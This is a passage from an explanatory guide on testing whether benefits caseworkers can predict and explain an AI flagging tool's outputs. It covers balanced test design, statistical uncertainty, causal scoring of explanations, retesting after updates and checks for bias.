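| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The two middle columns are the most informative part of the table. With explanations, students followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had merely made students more trusting, they would have corrected fewer wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for counting the two separately, because neither trust in an AI nor overall agreement with it shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. They found 22 studies that measured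 this ability in some form. Attempts to improve it, which included explanations and other changes, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

Students who read the AI's explanations scored 72.5%, which also beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This looks like human–AI synergy, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group answered the logic questions without the AI. Students seem unlikely to have reached 72.5% unaided, given how badly they did when they saw only the AI's answer.

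The results may have differed between the tasks partly because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can follow the AI's argument step by step and notice where it goes wrong. With the visual puzzles, a student had to turn a paragraph about shapes and positions back into a picture. But the experiments can't isolate this cause, because the AI models and the quality of their explanations also differed. The logic questions used ChatGPT-5, while the written explanations for the puzzles came from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because each group had 20 students.

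Some benefit decisions resemble the logic questions. If a tool's explanation is "the claimant has savings of £7,000, and the limit is £5,000", a caseworker can check both numbers. A caseworker can't check the explanation for a risk score in the same way. "Late returns often go with errors" may be true in general, but nothing in the file can confirm that this late return was a sign of an error. This may be why GPT-4o's explanations did not help people judge who would pass a class or have a high income.

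### Explaining where the tool goes wrong

Fok and Weld make a stronger claim, that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information about a tool's reliability can help even if it reveals nothing about the right answer in a particular case. A caseworker who is warned that a tool often makes mistakes on seasonal workers still doesn't know whether a certain fruit picker's claim is correct, but does know to spend more time on it and give the tool's flag less weight.

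Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report that people and AI performed better together when people received an explanation of the AI's weaknesses. In a dynamic control task, the situation keeps changing while the operator works, so the result may not carry over directly to someone reading claims at a desk.

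A warning about the tool's weaknesses also gives people information that isn't in the case file. A caseworker may know everything about a claimant and still not know that the tool does badly with irregular earnings. The delivery team can find such weaknesses by comparing the tool's past outputs with the correct decisions for different kinds of claim, but it needs enough cases of each kind. If the tool was wrong on 3 of 10 seasonal workers' claims, its true error rate for them could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and a warning based on those ten claims might lead caseworkers to look for errors in the wrong claims.

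## How to build and score a test before use

Suppose the benefits office is about to replace its points tool with a statistical model that also flags claims for review. It has 1,000 past claims that investigators checked thoroughly and that the delivery team did not use to build the model. The new tool is right about 900 of them. To find out whether caseworkers can predict and explain its flags, the office could combine methods from published experiments with some choices of its own:

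| Step | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | the caseworkers who will use the tool, and the delivery team | published guidance |
| Which claims | 20 past claims, half of them errors by the tool and half of them flagged | balancing right and wrong outputs is a published method; balancing flags as well is a proposal |
| What people see | practice claims with feedback, then test claims without it | published method |
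| Prediction score | share of outputs predicted correctly | published method |
| Explanation score | change the facts a person names and rerun the tool | published method; the marking scheme is a proposal |
| Pass mark | 16 of 20, with at least 3 of 5 in each group of claims | proposal |
| When to repeat | after an update that changes more than 5% of outputs | published evidence that updates disrupt people; the 5% is a proposal |

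The proposals rest only on arithmetic and argument, and another office could reasonably choose differently.

### Choosing people and claims

Ward's *Interpretability evaluation*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, describes evaluation by end users on the real task, as do Doshi-Velez and Kim. For this tool, the end users are caseworkers. Developers mostly need a global understanding, according to the companion page, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Interpretability requirements*. The delivery team could therefore take the same test with extra questions about the tool's overall behaviour, such as whether a longer time at one address ever makes a flag more likely.

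The choice of claims matters more than it might seem. The 1,000 past claims divide into four groups:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 820 | 30 |

On claims drawn at random, a caseworker who knows nothing about the tool can score well by giving the right decision every time or by always saying "no flag". Taking five claims from each of the four groups removes both advantages:

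| Way of answering | Random claims | Five from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the right decision | 90% | 50% |
| Always say "no flag" | 85% | 50% |
| Always say "flag" | 15% | 50% |

The office can convert a balanced test score into an estimate for everyday work. Suppose caseworkers predict 90% of outputs in the two groups where the tool is right and 50% in the two where it is wrong. They score 70% on the test. If the tool is right on 90% of ordinary claims, they would correctly predict 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of its outputs in everyday work. That is barely better than always predicting "no flag", even though the test shows that they have learned something about the tool, so the office should report both figures.

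### What people see

Caseworkers should see the file and the screen they will have at work, without the tool's output. Baer and colleagues gave people 20 practice cases, revealing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test cases without feedback. The typical participant finished in about 12 minutes, but a caseworker reading real files would need much longer. Baer and colleagues also turned away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. An office can't turn away its own staff, so it would have to explain the task again to anyone who failed.

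Hase and Bansal's safeguards apply here too, especially not letting people look back at practice claims and not showing explanations that give away the answer. To find out whether the explanations help, the office can show them to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers during practice.

Some questions should be about how changes to a claim would affect the tool's output. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* describes a test that is a useful template. Participants saw a short sequence of student actions and a model's label for it, then picked from a list the one change that would alter the label. They also rated their confidence in each answer. A caseworker could similarly choose which of four changes to a claim would clear a flag.

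If the tester makes the change and the caseworker predicts the result, the output should change in about half of the questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, many participants assumed that the model would answer a slightly altered question the same way as before. They were often right, so explanations could do little to improve their predictions.

### Working out the uncertainty in a result

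Suppose the caseworkers who practised without explanations predict 55 of 100 outputs correctly, and those who practised with explanations predict 70 of 100. The gain is 15 percentage points. If all 200 answers are independent, the standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by chance, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.068

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, either way, so it runs from roughly 2 to 28 points. The explanations probably helped, but the gain could be trivial or very large.

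The answers are not independent, however, if each group consists of five caseworkers who answer 20 questions each. One unusually good caseworker would contribute 20 good answers. Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample several patients from each clinic, and *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns that ignoring it generally makes intervals too narrow. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, called the *design effect*:

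design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per person. The ICC (intraclass correlation) is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person gets every answer right or every answer wrong. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Baer and colleagues' results give an idea of realistic ICCs. In the group with perfect heatmaps, scores had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If everyone had been equally good, luck over 20 questions would have produced a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The difference implies an ICC of about 0.22. In the group whose heatmaps were 85% correct, the standard deviation was 17.9 points and the implied ICC was about 0.09.

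| Who gave the 100 answers in each group | Design effect | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one answer each | 1 | 2 to 28 |
| 5 people, 20 answers each, ICC 0.09 | 2.7 | −7 to 37 |
| 5 people, 20 answers each, ICC 0.22 | 5.2 | −15 to 45 |

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because five people per group are too few to estimate reliably how much caseworkers differ. The 15-point gain that looked fairly convincing earlier could easily be due to chance.

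Recruiting more people helps far more than asking more questions. At an ICC of 0.22, the office would need 26 caseworkers in each group, answering 20 questions each, to get back to an interval of 2 to 28. If they answered 10 questions each, it would need 30 in each group. A small office can't do this alone, but several offices that plan to use the same tool could pool their results.

### Scoring explanations by rerunning the tool

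In the explanation test, a caseworker sees a flagged claim and names the fact or facts they think caused the flag. The tester changes those facts, leaves the rest of the claim alone and reruns the tool. If the flag clears, the caseworker has found a *but-for cause*, meaning the tool would not have flagged the claim without those facts. Courts use the same but-for test to decide who caused an injury.

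A tester can score an explanation by changing the fact it names and checking whether the tool's output changes. This method fails when either of two facts would have been enough to produce the output. Suppose the tool flags any claim with a shared bank account and any claim with a missing payslip, and one claim has both. A caseworker who names only one of these facts gets no credit, because the flag remains when the tester changes that fact, even though nothing else caused the flag.

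Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) counts both as causes, because the fire depends on each when the other is absent. Under the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

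The second definition suggests a marking scheme. A caseworker gets 2 marks if changing all the facts on their list clears the flag and every change is necessary. They get 1 mark if they list only part of such a set of facts, or a whole set plus unnecessary facts. Any other list gets 0. Without the rule about unnecessary facts, a caseworker could get full marks by listing everything on the form.

The points tool shows how this works. For the claim with a late return, a change of address and self-employment, the marks would be:

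| Caseworker's answer | Marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late return | 2 | removing it leaves 3 points and no flag |
| Change of address and self-employment | 2 | removing both leaves 3 points, but removing either alone leaves a flag |
| Self-employment | 1 | part of the pair above |
| Late return and self-employment | 1 | self-employment was unnecessary |
| Overpaid last year | 0 | the tool has no data on this |

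A model with 400 facts needs more reruns, because pairing one named fact with each of the others takes 399. This is easy with a statistical model but may be expensive with a large language model. With so many pairs, naming an unimportant fact may sometimes earn a mark because one pair happens to change the model's output on a borderline claim. The tester should therefore also score some randomly chosen facts to see how many marks guessing would earn.

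*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) adds a second measure. The first, necessity, is how often the output changes when only the named fact changes. The second, sufficiency, is how often the output stays the same when the named fact is fixed and the others vary. In the points tool, fixing the late return and varying the other two facts gives four possible claims. Three of them get a flag, so the late return's sufficiency is 75%. The change of address has a sufficiency of 50%. In practice, the tester should give more weight to combinations that are common among real claims.

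This scoring can also expose bad charts. Mothilal and colleagues found that the factors LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. On two datasets, one about incomes and one about credit, they found more ways to change the output by altering factors outside the top three than by altering any one of the top three. In a hospital model with over 200 factors, changing LIME's third-ranked factor altered the output more often than changing its first. A caseworker who read such a chart perfectly could still fail the explanation test. The office should score the chart's top factor as if it were a caseworker's answer, because retraining staff won't help if the chart itself does badly.

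For a fact with many possible values, such as income, the tester should try several realistic ones. Rerunning the unchanged claim first also makes sense, because some tools, including many language models, can give different outputs for the same input.

Multiple-choice answers are quicker to mark than free text. When Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the AI's pattern in their own words, they needed two coders to classify the answers, and the coders initially agreed on 173 of 200. But free text can reveal misunderstandings that the multiple-choice options don't cover, so a few open questions are worth including.

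### What counts as a pass

With a pass mark of 16 out of 20 on the prediction test, a guesser would pass only about 6 times in 1,000. On balanced claims, someone who can predict 60% of outputs would pass 5% of the time, and someone who can predict 90% would pass 96% of the time. The mark is less fair to someone who can predict exactly 80%, who would fail more than a third of the time. A second attempt with new claims would help, but it would also give guessers another chance to pass.

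Without the requirement of 3 out of 5 in each group, someone could reach 16 while missing four of the five claims where the tool overlooks an error. For explanations, the office could require 15 of 20 marks across ten flagged claims, provided that answers citing random facts score far lower.

Caseworkers should have to pass both tests. Many people who predicted Baer and colleagues' AI well could not name its pattern, and some who could name it predicted less well. In the group with 85% correct heatmaps, 17 people named the right pattern, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the outputs. If one caseworker fails, they probably need more training. If most fail, the office should examine the tool and its explanations before blaming the staff.

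The office also needs to decide in advance how large a gain would justify paying for explanations. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues registered 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20, as the difference that would matter. By that standard, even the narrowest interval above, from 2 to 28 points, would show that the explanations helped but would not establish a gain of at least 10 points.

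### When to repeat the test after an update

A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if it makes new kinds of mistake. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a game in which people either accepted an AI's label for an object or worked out the answer themselves. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working it out earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label would have earned nothing on average, and people had to learn which objects it got wrong. An update halfway through the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85%. People did worse than with no update if it introduced errors on new kinds of object, and better if it introduced no new errors.

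Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version of the benefits tool gets 900 of 1,000 claims right and the new version gets 930 right, including 855 of the original 900. The compatibility score is 855 ÷ 900 = 95%. Even with this high score, 45 of the new version's 70 errors, or nearly two thirds, are on claims that the old version got right, where caseworkers had reason to trust the tool.

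For a yes-or-no tool, the number of changed outputs is easier to use as a trigger for a new test. The update introduced 45 errors and corrected 75, so it changed 120 of the 1,000 outputs, or 12%, well above the proposed limit of 5%. Half of the claims in the new test should come from those 120, so that a caseworker who perfectly remembers the old version will score only 50%.

Waiting for complaints is a poor alternative because users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it perform worse, according to evidence cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025). *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that performance eventually recovers as people relearn the tool, but this may take longer if they don't understand how its reasoning has changed. Their retraining could usefully start with a list of claims whose outputs changed.

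### Using language models as test-takers

Testing caseworkers takes time, so a delivery team may want to have a language model take the test instead. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues examined this idea by asking four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on six datasets, including film reviews, news and short biographies. In the fullest version, the language model read a description of the task, 20 examples with the classifier's outputs, and explanations. It then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts. As in the balanced test for caseworkers, the classifier was wrong about half of the texts.

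The language models often solved the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's outputs. On one set of film reviews, their predictions matched the classifier only 45–53% of the time, but the predictions made without examples matched the correct answers more than 90% of the time. A caseworker who knew every right answer but nothing about the tool would do the same.

On several other datasets, test-takers scored above 70% without seeing any examples or explanations. To score that high, they had to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both. So even a balanced test gives some advantage to test-takers who know the task, if they tend to make the same errors as the tool.

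For three of the four language models, the most useful type of explanation generally raised scores by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The fourth, Llama 3.1, mostly did worse with explanations. Explicitly telling a language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues think the language models relied mainly on what they already knew about the task, though they don't claim to have proved that the models didn't use the explanations.

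To prevent this, an earlier method replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the language model had to learn from the examples and explanations. But this creates a second shortcut, because an explanation can reveal what "Class_0" means. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that only named the class. When the names were hidden, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than giving no explanation. It had no advantage over giving no explanation when the names were visible. A team that ranked explanations by their scores with hidden names would have chosen one with no information about how the classifier works.

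Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge. They also recommend adding a sham explanation like theirs as a check, reporting results separately for several capable language models, and repeating the test enough times to report the effect's size and statistical significance. Their models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might behave differently.

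Automated test-takers may still be useful for rejecting poor explanations before staff spend time on them. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), researchers trained an algorithm on the information a person would see. It did relatively well with explanations that people found useful and worse with the others. The benefits office could use this kind of screening to cut six designs to two before testing with caseworkers. It should not count a language model's score as evidence that its staff understand the tool.

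### Two objections

An office can still need the tool even if its caseworkers can predict every flag, because software is faster and more consistent. It can apply a simple rule to 50,000 claims overnight, while a caseworker who knows the rule perfectly might need five minutes for each one. A flag also only starts a review, so caseworkers who can predict the flag don't necessarily know what the review will find.

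The objection is much stronger for a tool that finds patterns people can't see. GPT-4 diagnosed the radiologists' cases more accurately than they did, and a rule requiring them to predict all its answers might have kept a useful tool out of a hospital. Guo and colleagues argue that what matters is whether people make better decisions, and that predicting a model's output is only a stand-in for that. Lowering the pass mark would therefore be reasonable for a complex tool that has improved decisions in a trial.

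But caseworkers would still need to know where such a tool goes wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' game, people could earn money only by learning this, but didn't have to predict every label. The office could show caseworkers a claim and the tool's output and ask whether the output is right. If half the outputs in the test are wrong, someone who always trusts the tool would score 50%.

The other objection, that people can predict a biased tool perfectly, is true, and no pass mark can fix this. If a tool flags every self-employed claimant, caseworkers will soon notice and score 20 out of 20. They may also pass the explanation test, since "self-employed" is the real reason for the flag. Baer and colleagues point out that an explanation can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the task.

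The office therefore has to check for bias separately, which it can do using the same 1,000 claims and without any predictions from caseworkers. Of these claims, 890 contained no error, and the tool wrongly flagged 70 of those. Suppose 190 of the 890 came from self-employed people, and the tool flagged 38 of those claims, or 20%. It flagged 32 of the other 700, or less than 5%.

The prediction test can help find biases that nobody thought to look for. For each claim, caseworkers can write down what they expect the tool to do and what they think it should do. If they correctly predict 40 flags that they consider wrong, and 30 of those concern people who recently moved, the tester can change the address history in those claims and rerun the tool. This won't work if the caseworkers share the tool's bias, because they will consider the flags justified.
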